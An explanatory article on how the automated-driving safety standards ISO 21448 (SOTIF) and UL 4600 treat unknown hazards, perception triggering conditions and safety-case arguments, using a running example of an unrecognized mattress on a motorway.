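# Unknown hazards and perception triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and UL 4600

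## Why a perception system without faults can still cause harm

ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and UL 4600, published by UL Standards & Engagement, are safety standards for partly or fully self-driving vehicles. Both deal with accidents in which a vehicle harms someone even though every component works as built, for instance because the vehicle's software does not recognize an object in the road. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance falls short. Part of that risk comes from situations the development team has not thought of, and safety engineers disagree about how a developer could argue that this part is small enough.

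### From sensor data to a list of objects

Most automated vehicles carry cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records color and texture but gives distance only indirectly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of measured points in space. Radar uses radio waves and measures speed well but shape poorly. Perception software, much of it machine-learned, combines the data from these sensors. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, describe the usual result as a "world model" containing a list of objects, with one entry for each road user or other movable object around the vehicle.

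A perception system creates each entry in its object list in three steps. Detection picks out a cluster of lidar points or a region of the camera image that probably belongs to one object. Classification gives that object a label from a fixed set, such as car, truck, pedestrian, cyclist or animal. Engineers choose the set before training, and annotators mark examples of each label in recorded drives for the network to learn from. Tracking then links detections over time to give the entry a position, size and velocity. Trackers commonly require several detections in a row before confirming an entry, because a single detection is often noise.

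The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from this list. It predicts how each entry will move over the next few seconds, and the prediction depends heavily on the label, because a pedestrian may step sideways, unlike a parked truck. The planner then selects a path that stays clear of all the predicted positions. Some vehicles also give the planner an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of space contain an object of any kind. Where the list is the only input, an object missing from it has no effect on the path.

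### A mattress in the lane

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van and lies in the middle lane of a motorway. The label set has no entry for mattresses, and no training recording shows one. An automated vehicle approaches at 30 meters per second (108 km/h). Assume, for illustration, that its brakes act after half a second and then slow it at 6 m/s². It needs 15 meters for the delay and 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 meters for the braking, 90 in total. If the planner starts to respond only when the mattress is 60 meters away, the vehicle has 45 meters left to brake and hits the mattress at about 68 km/h.

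The perception software may miss the mattress altogether. The mattress is low and flat, so its lidar points blend into those of the road surface, and no region of the camera image scores high enough to receive a label. The object list then shows an empty lane, and the vehicle keeps its speed. Hoss and colleagues call this existence uncertainty, and testers count the missed object as a false negative.

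The perception system may also detect the mattress but give it the wrong class. An ordinary classifier outputs its highest-scoring label, even when none of its labels fits. Suppose the label is "animal" and the planner predicts that the animal will leave the lane. The vehicle then slows a little and waits for the lane to clear. The harm comes from the wrong prediction, even if the mattress's recorded position and size are exactly right.

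Perception software can detect a mattress on the road and still dismiss it as harmless. Engineers build in filters to ignore things like plastic bags, leaves and clouds of exhaust, because a car that brakes hard for each of them will eventually be hit from behind. The same filters also discard a mattress that the software mistakes for a sheet of cardboard. Sometimes the mistake starts with a bad measurement, such as a height estimate that is far too low. This is close to what Hoss and colleagues call state uncertainty, which they illustrate with a road user whose speed the software underestimates.

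In each case the mattress is an unrecognized object, meaning one that perception misses, assigns to a wrong class or cannot classify. A developer who lowers the detection threshold to catch the mattress will get more of the opposite error, in which the system reacts to a hazard that isn't there. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a clear highway.

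### Why none of these errors is a fault

ISO 26262 has been the main safety standard for car electronics since 2011. It deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the series, covers the risks of random hardware failures and systematic failures, the latter caused by mistakes in design or production. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy that follows the ISO 26262 wording, defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure.

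One of ISO's own examples in that volume illustrates the definition. A system compares two temperature sensors, and if their readings differ by 5 °C or more, it treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. The vehicle approaching the mattress has no such fault to detect. Its sensors measure what they should, and its network performs the computation it learned in training. Replacing the lidar and the computer with new ones would not change how the vehicle responds to the mattress, and the next vehicle off the production line would respond the same way.

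Gaps such as a missing label require different measures from systematic faults, although ISO concedes that they could be classed as systematic faults because they result from engineers' mistakes. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. Drawing on earlier work, Hoss and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that ISO 26262 presupposes developers can specify everything a function must do, when nobody can fully specify perception except by defining a training set. Engineers supply examples because there is no checkable rule for identifying pedestrians from pixels. If the examples contain no mattress, there may be no requirement from which the vehicle's behavior could deviate.

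ISO 21448 therefore has its own term, functional insufficiency, for a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can contribute to hazardous behavior. The mattress example could involve either. Perhaps the specification never mentioned debris, as in ISO's example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. Or perhaps the specification required the vehicle to stop for any obstacle above a certain height, and the perception software was not good enough to meet that requirement.

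The same collision can thus belong to different standards, depending on its cause. Applied to the mattress, ISO's division of labor looks like this:

| What went wrong | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| A cracked connector cuts off the lidar | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error deletes the mattress from the object list | ISO 26262 |
| Everything works, but perception does not recognize the mattress | ISO 21448 |
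| The driver of a car that needs supervision has fallen asleep | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, as foreseeable misuse |
| An attacker exploits a security hole and deletes the mattress from the list | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) expressly excluded the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. This was less of a problem while a driver watched the road and the electronics did narrow jobs, but it became one once functions depended on software to interpret the surroundings. The third edition, now in preparation, seems likely to keep the exclusion, since the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* repeats it. A twelve-week ballot on that draft opened on 14 October 2026.

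### Who is driving, and where

The danger from an unrecognized mattress depends on whether a person is also monitoring the road. ISO uses the levels of driving automation defined by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest. At Level 2, it does both, while the driver monitors the road and must step in when needed. At Level 3, the system also does the monitoring, but a user must be ready to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 system needs no such user. If it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a lower-risk state itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. A Level 5 system does the same, with no restriction on where or when it can drive. An attentive driver in a Level 2 car can see the mattress and brake, but nobody in a Level 4 car is responsible for doing so.

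Systems at Levels 1 to 4 have a limited operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which their developers designed them to operate. It can include road types, weather, time of day and the vehicle's own speed. Developers often reduce risk by narrowing the ODD. A lower speed limit would help with the mattress, because halving the speed cuts the illustrative stopping distance from 90 meters to about 26. But the vehicle could not enforce an ODD that excluded the mattress itself. It can check whether it is snowing or whether it has left its mapped area, but not whether the road ahead is free of things its perception does not recognize.

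A developer could not claim that debris on the road is unforeseeable. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, include debris in the lane in a table of example objects for ODD analysis. Developers therefore know about the general hazard, but they do not know which particular objects their perception systems will fail on, or under what circumstances.

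Some risk, called residual risk, remains after every safety measure. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and calls it unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify whose judgment counts. The developer presents its position in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. For the mattress, a safety case would need to include, besides a record of passed tests, a reason to believe that the objects missing from those tests do not add up to an unreasonable risk.

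### How the two standards came about

ISO first addressed the gap in January 2019 with *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448), a 54-page publicly available specification. This is a preliminary type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The specification was intended for emergency braking and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. It could also be used for higher levels, with the warning that additional measures might be necessary.

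ISO replaced it in June 2022 with the full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The standard has 181 pages and extends to every level from 1 to 5. It also has a new clause on the operation phase, after customers begin using the function, and a separate clause on evaluating scenarios that the developers have not identified. The operation clause matters for the mattress because developers may first learn of such an object from a vehicle already on the road.

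A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body, work began on 14 October 2025 in the ISO working group that also handles functional safety. The latest recorded step for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which keeps the same title, is a working-draft study that started on 3 July 2026. Committee and public drafts are still to come. The project's scope statement repeats that of 2022 word for word, so there is no sign yet of a change in what ISO 21448 covers and what it leaves to ISO 26262. The 2022 text remains in force until the new edition appears.

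UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) places human drivers' vigilance and readiness to take back control outside the standard's scope. A Level 2 car therefore falls under ISO 21448 but mostly not under UL 4600. UL 4600 centers on the safety case and gives long lists of matters to consider for it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) dates a draft to March 2019, the first edition to April 2020, the second to March 2022 and the third, which added trucks, to March 2023. In mid-2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the third edition as the most recent. The publisher said in 2023 that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard.

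### Legal force and access

Both standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding, but lawmakers have moved toward the same ideas. The EU approval rules require a safety concept that covers both fault and non-fault conditions, which is roughly how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide the subject. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. Manufacturers do not have to follow UL 4600 to present a safety case, though they may find it a convenient way to prepare one. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed, in a document that GlobalAutoRegs lists, that UN vehicle rules require manufacturers to run a management system for artificial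 intelligence aligned with standards including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which could give ISO 21448 more official weight.

Registered visitors can read UL Standards & Engagement's whole library, including UL 4600, on screen for free, one page at a time, but must pay for downloads and printed copies (*Digital View*, 2025). ISO 21448 costs 227 Swiss francs. Its free preview contains the foreword, introduction, scope and all the definitions, including that of "triggering condition", but ends before the clauses on how to evaluate known and unknown scenarios. To find out what the clause on unknown scenarios says, readers must buy the standard or rely on people who have.

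## How ISO 21448 defines unknown hazardous scenarios and triggering conditions

Some engineers who have bought ISO 21448 describe its clauses in their own publications. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, quote the 2022 edition closely to establish what traffic data a manufacturer needs. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, work out how much test driving the same clauses imply. Together with the free definitions, the two accounts show how the standard connects an object on the road with a claim about risk.

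### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 models an accident as a chain of causes that begins with a scenario. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the surroundings, linked by actions and events such as a tree falling across the street. Some scenarios contain a triggering condition, which activates a functional insufficiency and so sets off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behavior. If the insufficiency is in a single component, the immediate result is an "output insufficiency", an inadequate output from that component. That output, alone or together with others, contributes to hazardous behavior of the whole vehicle. This behavior causes a hazard, a potential source of harm. Harm occurs if the surroundings make it possible and nobody regains control in time.

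In the mattress example, the scenario might start with the automated vehicle following a truck at 30 meters per second. The truck changes lanes, revealing a gray mattress 100 meters ahead. The triggering condition is a low, flat object whose lidar points merge with those of the road. It activates an insufficiency in the perception software, which has no label for the object and discards low-scoring detections. The output insufficiency is an object list that shows an empty lane. The hazardous behavior is that the vehicle keeps its speed, and the hazard is a collision at motorway speed. The collision may injure someone, perhaps because the vehicle spins into the next lane.

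ISO 21448 separates the source of harm from factors that only contribute to it, such as traffic in the next lane or the lack of a driver who could brake. This matters to testers because hazardous behavior can occur without harm, and a developer who counts only collisions will miss those cases. For example, if a gust of wind lifts the mattress off the road a second before impact, no one is hurt, but the vehicle has behaved exactly as it did in the version with the crash.

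At Level 2, the driver monitors the road, so harm requires more conditions to occur together. In ISO's example, a highway assistant uses a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition makes the system steer a wrong path, and another prevents the camera from detecting the inattention.

Triggering conditions depend on the system. A mattress lying flat on the road may be a triggering condition for a vehicle whose lidar can't distinguish it from the asphalt, but not for a vehicle that detects it at 120 meters. No list of triggering conditions could therefore be complete for all vehicles, and a software update can change the list for the same vehicle. ISO 21448 lets developers call a condition a "potential" triggering condition until they have established that it triggers a hazardous reaction, and it uses the same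 word for insufficiencies whose effect has not yet been established.

### When several components fall short together

In the published edition of ISO 21448, an insufficiency "contributes" to hazardous behavior. The 2021 draft used "leading to" instead, which is a poor description when a vehicle has several sensors and only a combination of errors causes hazardous behavior. The published edition has a separate term, multiple-point functional insufficiency, for a weakness in one component that is dangerous only when combined with weaknesses in others.

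Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, calculate a simplified example. A vehicle brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. After an allowance for the limited data, their failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vehicle fails only if two sensors miss the same pedestrian, so if the misses are independent, the probability is about

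(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 91,000 encounters. Testers who treated the vehicle as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis. Unrecognized objects are a good reason to doubt that assumption, because an object such as a thin gray mattress may be hard for camera, lidar and radar alike to detect. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves an object that causes two sensors to fail at once. The vehicle then fails on average at least once in 10,000 encounters, nine times as often as calculated, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of containing no such object.

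### Whether a missing label is a gap in the specification

Both kinds of functional insufficiency, insufficient specification and limited performance, need a triggering condition to activate them. ISO 21448 describes an insufficient specification as "possibly incomplete", so a specification that is complete but wrong also counts. The standard's examples of limited performance include too little computing power and too short a sensor range.

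The missing mattress label can be either kind of insufficiency, depending on what the developers wrote down. If their only requirements for perception are the label list and the instructions for annotators, the network meets its requirements in full, and the insufficiency is one of specification. ISO counts derived requirements as part of the specification, even if a company does not call them that. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. If nobody has written a requirement about them, analysts who follow ISO 26262 derive no safety measure. Under ISO 21448, analysts also look for missing requirements.

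If the developers did require the vehicle to stop for any obstacle above a certain height, the label list is only their means of meeting that requirement, and a network that overlooks the mattress has a performance insufficiency. Rewriting the requirement won't remove the insufficiency. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 meters, with a distance error of at most 1 meter. They argue that no current perception system can meet this requirement with certainty and that enough testing will always reveal a violation.

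The two kinds of gap differ mainly in how people find them. A careful reviewer can notice that debris is missing by reading the specification, but developers need data to learn that the network overlooks gray foam at 90 meters. Developers have to look for both, and ISO notes that either may be unknown at any point in the system's life.

Werling and colleagues doubt that separating insufficiencies from faults is worthwhile at Level 3 and above, because developers must keep two sets of documents consistent although much of the work is the same. The BMW framework avoids the term "safety of the intended functionality" on the ground that nobody intends a vehicle to fail to detect a pedestrian. ISO counters that insufficiencies need different measures. That is true of a missing label, which no hardware check would reveal, but it doesn't show that developers need a separate process for insufficiencies.

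### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts each scenario relevant to a function into one of four areas, according to whether the developers know of it and whether it causes hazardous behavior. The examples here are invented.

| Area | Type of scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Testers have stood a mattress upright in the lane, and the vehicle stops |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Testers have found that the vehicle overlooks a mattress lying flat at dusk |
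| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Nobody has thought of a mattress wrapped in shiny film, and the vehicle would hit it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nobody has thought of a mattress on top of a bicycle, but the vehicle would stop |

Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote the aims as evaluating the risk in area 2 and reducing it by modifying the function, and relying on an adequate verification and validation strategy for area 3. Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2 but does not in itself make the vehicle safer. Engineers must then change something, and if the change works, the scenario moves to area 1. Retraining a network can also move scenarios out of area 1, because it may change how the vehicle responds to objects it used to handle well.

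Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, because risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. Suppose area 3 contains 1,000 scenarios, each of which occurs once in 10 billion kilometers. Together they occur once in 10 million kilometers. A single scenario in area 2 that occurs once per million kilometers is ten times as frequent as all 1,000 combined. A team could discover 900 of the unknown scenarios and report that area 3 had shrunk by 90 percent while doing very little to reduce the total risk.

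The number of scenarios is somewhat arbitrary because ISO's definition of a scenario includes no rule for deciding when two scenarios are the same. A mattress at 60 meters and one at 61 meters could be one scenario or two. The four areas are useful for explaining the purpose of the work, but they can't be used to measure it.

### What "unknown" can mean

Clause 3 of ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but not "known" or "unknown", even though a scenario can be unknown in different ways that require different remedies.

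Some conditions have not occurred to anyone, so nobody has recorded them, tested for them or ruled them out. A child's paddling pool rolling down the motorway on its edge might be one.

In other cases, the developers know every condition but have never considered them together. The vehicle may handle a flat mattress, low sun and a wet road separately but fail when it meets all three at once. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, allow more than a million combinations, so even a team with an excellent list cannot consider them all.

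Developers may also know a condition without knowing how it affects their system. They know that mattresses fall off vans, for example, but may not know whether their particular network, with its particular threshold, will overlook one. According to Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, such effects are hard to predict because machine-learned systems may react unpredictably to new events and behave inconsistently when inputs are similar. A successful test with a white mattress is therefore limited evidence about a gray one. The running example belongs mostly in this category, since the EU approval rules already list debris in the lane.

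The definitions allow for all these cases. Area 3 includes conditions that nobody has thought of. For combinations, ISO notes that several conditions can gradually build up to hazardous behavior. The term "potential triggering condition" fits a known condition whose effect is still unknown. Methods for finding combinations are the best developed, because a computer can vary and recombine parameters that someone has already named. ISO 34502, a related standard on scenario-based evaluation, has an annex on constrained random testing to identify "unknown critical scenarios" (ISO, 2022). Such testing could generate a mattress in low sun on a wet road, but it could generate a paddling pool only if someone had put one in the simulator.

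Without that definition, a developer can list "debris in lane" as a known condition, test with a tire and a wooden pallet, and consider the condition covered. A mattress would then fall into a known category even though its effect is unknown, and ISO's definitions do not specify whether the developer should treat it as a known or an unknown scenario.

### Clauses 5 and 6: the specification and the hazards

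ISO describes ISO 21448 as a "general argument framework and guidance", but it also contains requirements. Reichenbächer and colleagues read "shall" as a requirement and "can" as a recommendation. They say that to claim conformity, developers must achieve the objectives stated in each clause and document the evidence in that clause's prescribed outputs, called "work products". Developers can largely choose their own methods for reaching an objective. The four annexes, about 120 of the document's 181 pages, are guidance only.

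Clause 5 covers specification and design. Developers have to describe the function, and the standard offers considerations on architecture, likely performance insufficiencies and countermeasures. In the mattress example, someone should decide at this stage which objects the vehicle must react to and at what distance.

In clause 6, developers identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for the residual risk, based on a principle they select. Betschinske and colleagues explain that developers first filter hazardous behaviors, and may set one aside only if each hazard it could cause is either controllable in general or harmless. Developers do not consider how often the situation arises when they apply this filter, whereas under ISO 26262 low exposure lowers the safety rating. They therefore cannot exclude an object from the analysis just because it is rare.

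In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) compare ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 using a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The perception system may misclassify a road as suitable and activate the function. The team rates this event "QM" under ISO 26262, which means that ordinary quality management suffices. Under ISO 21448, the same event calls for an evaluation of the residual risk because it could cause severe injuries and the driver can normally, but not always, control it.

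Frequency matters later, in clause 6, which requires developers to distinguish how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the vehicle is in a scenario where the hazard can do harm. If they use the second figure to argue that the risk is lower, Reichenbächer and colleagues report, they must account for any statistical dependence between the two. Suppose a vehicle meets one mattress per million kilometers and drives half its distance on roads fast enough for a collision to injure someone. Multiplying the two figures gives one dangerous encounter per 2 million kilometers. But the straps that hold mattresses on vehicles mostly fail at speed. If nine mattresses in ten lie on fast roads, the true figure is one per 1.1 million kilometers, and multiplying understates the risk by almost half.

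### Clause 7: looking for triggering conditions

The objective of Clause 7 is to identify and evaluate potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions. Separate subclauses cover planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as activating a motorway function in a city. In the 2021 draft, the clause's title had "potential" only before the insufficiencies. ISO added it before the triggering conditions in 2022, which is more accurate because developers at this stage mostly have suspicions rather than findings.

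Developers must conduct the search systematically and document its results, but they can choose their sources. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention requirements analysis, accident data from on-board recorders, and analysis of the operational design domain (ODD), use cases and scenarios. They add that experience from vehicles in the field "can" inform the search. Developers also choose the search technique, which makes a large difference to what they find.

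An analyst could identify the mattress by starting from either the component or accident records. Starting from the component, the analyst notes that the lidar separates objects from the road by height, asks what lies flat on a motorway, and lists mattresses, sheets of plywood and strips of tire tread. An analyst who starts from the records finds collisions with lost cargo and asks which components would have difficulty detecting it. In ISO's example of the emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the low accuracy of perception.

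Analysts can account for a mattress on the road without thinking of mattresses specifically. A potential triggering condition such as "solid object, 10 to 30 centimeters high, with the color of the road" covers the mattress and many other objects that nobody has named. The wording of these categories matters because overly narrow ones make the list endless, while an overly broad one such as "debris" makes a couple of passed tests seem to prove more than they do.

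The team then estimates whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues describe a loop back to clause 6, because a newly found condition can reveal a hazard the earlier analysis missed. The step ends with a decision on whether the developers can achieve the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) without modifying the function. That decision is based only on the conditions found so far. A search that misses conditions makes the vehicle look safer, which is one reason the standard also needs clause 11.

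### Clauses 8 to 10: changing the function and testing what is known

If the response is unacceptable, developers modify the function under clause 8. The listed options include improving the system, restricting the function and handing over authority to the driver. For example, a developer could add a detector for obstacles of any type or reduce the maximum speed. A handover would do little in the mattress scenario, because the vehicle can request one only when it detects that it has reached a limit, and an empty object list does not indicate a limit. After any modification, the process starts again at clause 5.

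Clause 9 requires a verification and validation strategy with validation targets. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote its requirement that the strategy "shall consider the sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". The methods are optional, but developers must define and justify an appropriate effort for each one they select. As an example of a validation target, ISO gives "no hazardous behaviour" during an endurance run of Y hours, but it does not specify a value for Y.

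Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Developers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately and then test the integrated system. For example, once the team has identified a flat mattress as a triggering condition, it can put one on a test track and measure how far away the vehicle detects it. The residual risk from known hazardous scenarios is not unreasonable if their probability meets the validation targets. Reichenbächer and colleagues conclude that developers must therefore know how often those scenarios occur on real roads, which is hard to find out for mattresses.

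### Clause 11: unknown scenarios

Clause 11 is less than three pages long. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, its objective requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from hazardous scenarios they have not identified meets the acceptance criteria. The verification and validation activities as a whole must also cover the possible scenario space representatively. The required work products are the validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk.

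Late in the drafting of ISO 21448, in 2021, ISO still called the clause on unknown scenarios "Evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)". The published title drops "hazardous" and the reference to Area 3. The new wording is more accurate because a team cannot select unknown hazardous scenarios for evaluation when it learns whether a scenario is hazardous only by encountering it. The team can instead expose the vehicle to scenarios it did not choose in advance and record what happens.

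The standard offers several methods for finding unknown scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues cite systematic or random variation of scenario parameters, while Betschinske and colleagues name the exploration of real-world scenarios and long-term fleet testing. Once developers find a scenario, it becomes known, and they evaluate or remedy it. The argument about residual risk concerns the scenarios that remain unknown.

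ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, a distance or a method. The introductory clause 4 suggests statistical testing for unknown scenarios, and Annex C gives a worked example for emergency braking, but only as guidance. The developer therefore defines what is "sufficient", and an assessor accepts or rejects that definition. If hazardous events occur independently and at a constant rate, a developer who chooses 80 percent confidence needs only about a third of the event-free driving required for 99 percent. Betschinske and colleagues find no wide agreement on how much testing is enough.

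A team can check whether its test drives are representative by comparing them with known statistics on road types, weather and traffic, but it cannot compare them with the distribution of things it has never noticed. Reichenbächer and colleagues propose estimating how often scenarios occur from data that production vehicles record about their own movements and those of nearby road users. This should work well for their main example, a car that cuts in and then brakes. If the sensors never reported a mattress, however, the data would not include it, though they might show the car in front swerving for no apparent reason.

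Werling and colleagues observe that, for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the acceptable risk of the vehicle down into a performance that engineers can verify for each component, but "stays vague" on how. The standard mentions essential statistical methods, such as simulating many random variations of a drive, without explaining them. A perception team must therefore work out for itself how many unrecognized objects per million kilometers it may allow.

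Under clause 12, developers review all the work products, argue that they have achieved SOTIF and recommend for or against release. The quality of their argument about unknown scenarios therefore depends on the strategy they chose under clause 9 and the criteria they set under clause 6. Before release, they must also define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, under clause 13.

### What the newer documents add for machine-learned perception

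Two newer documents supplement ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for vehicle systems that use AI. It focuses on machine learning but leaves out the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. Its additions include a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a more precise definition of the inputs a system has to handle, and a life cycle for datasets.

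The dataset life cycle is the addition most relevant to the mattress example. It includes a safety analysis of the data, in which engineers could ask which objects commonly lie on motorways but never appear in the training recordings. The 2024 draft of ISO also has an annex section on "out of distribution data", meaning inputs unlike those in the training data, and how to mitigate their effects. A team using ISO 21448 alone might discover the missing label only after a bad test result, whereas the specification gives it a reason to examine the data before training.

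ISO/PAS 8800 gives no number for residual risk either. The draft's introduction says it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low level because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. ISO instead offers principles for building a project-specific argument. Werling and colleagues object that the specification assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, a step that ISO 21448 leaves vague.

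ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the whole automated vehicle, from choosing risk acceptance criteria to field monitoring. It combines requirements with "example solutions", such as validating a system by computing collision rates. A 17-page annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025.

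A draft of ISO/TS 5083 went further than ISO 21448 on the amount of testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote its suggestion that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. They point out that deriving the distance for higher levels of automation in the same way as for Level 2 gives a distance too long to drive. The draft's distance is feasible, but a developer who adopts it needs other evidence to cover the gap between it and the derived distance. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

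## What UL 4600 requires a safety case to say about unknowns

ISO 21448 has less than three pages on unknown scenarios and leaves developers to build most of the argument about them. UL 4600 is a standard for the safety argument, and much of its 281-page first edition lists things that a developer might forget. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives two examples, lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tire treads on a freshly paved black road. The treads pose nearly the same problem as the gray mattress because they lie flat and match the road's color.

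### Claims, evidence and assessors

A safety case under UL 4600 consists of claims, arguments for them and evidence. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives the example of a claim that a system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the vehicle detects pedestrians and maneuvers around them, or stops if it can't. Each step becomes a smaller claim with its own evidence, such as tests, analyses or simulations. In the mattress example, the main claim could be that the vehicle avoids solid objects in its lane. One smaller claim would be that perception detects them at least 90 meters ahead, the illustrative stopping distance at 30 meters per second.

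Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600 and has written much of the public explanation of it. He told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case," as opposed to the product. UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard also does not require any particular technology, such as lidar. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but any reasonable way of listing hazards can be acceptable.

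Engineers who need a tolerable error rate have to find it outside UL 4600. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), a study of driverless trains, notes that the standard has no quantitative requirements of this kind. For the error in which the detector reports "no obstacle" although one is present, the study uses the rate for safety integrity level 3, a grade from functional safety standards, on the ground that a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train.

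Conformity with UL 4600 depends on two assessments, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021). In a self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may work for the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard, without disclosing the case. The developer receives no special certification and does not have to tell the public anything.

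An auditor could notice that a safety case has no argument about debris, or that no test supports a claim about debris. The self-assessors are mainly responsible for judging whether the team tested with the right debris, and they may be colleagues of the people who chose the tests.

### Clauses and prompt elements

The requirements for the safety case are in chapters 5 to 17. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group that includes several Volkswagen company employees, describes how the 2023 edition arranges them. Each chapter consists of numbered clauses, and each clause has prompt elements that detail what the safety case should address. A prompt element can be mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Some entries are instead labelled "pitfall".

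Clause 14.6.2, for instance, requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates. When they analyze an update's effect on safety, prompt 14.6.2.2 also requires them to consider whether the safety performance indicators (SPIs) need updating. SPIs are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. Suppose a team lowers the detection threshold after a near miss with a mattress. The new software reports more real objects but also more shadows. An indicator that counts objects detected late will start to count the shadows too, so the limit the team set for the old software no longer means the same thing.

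Ratiu and colleagues cite several other prompts from the 2023 edition relevant to rare objects, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites one on adding up risk.

| Prompt | Subject of the clause | What the prompt adds | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.3.2 | Evidence about aspects that are difficult to reproduce | Use SPIs | Required |
| 6.1.1.3.a | Risk assessment | Sum the risks of the whole vehicle | Highly recommended |
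| 6.5.1.3 | Methods of reducing risk | Estimate the remaining risk from early warning signs, then correct the estimate against actual losses | Highly recommended |
| 14.6.2.2 | Software updates | Consider whether the SPIs need updating | Required |
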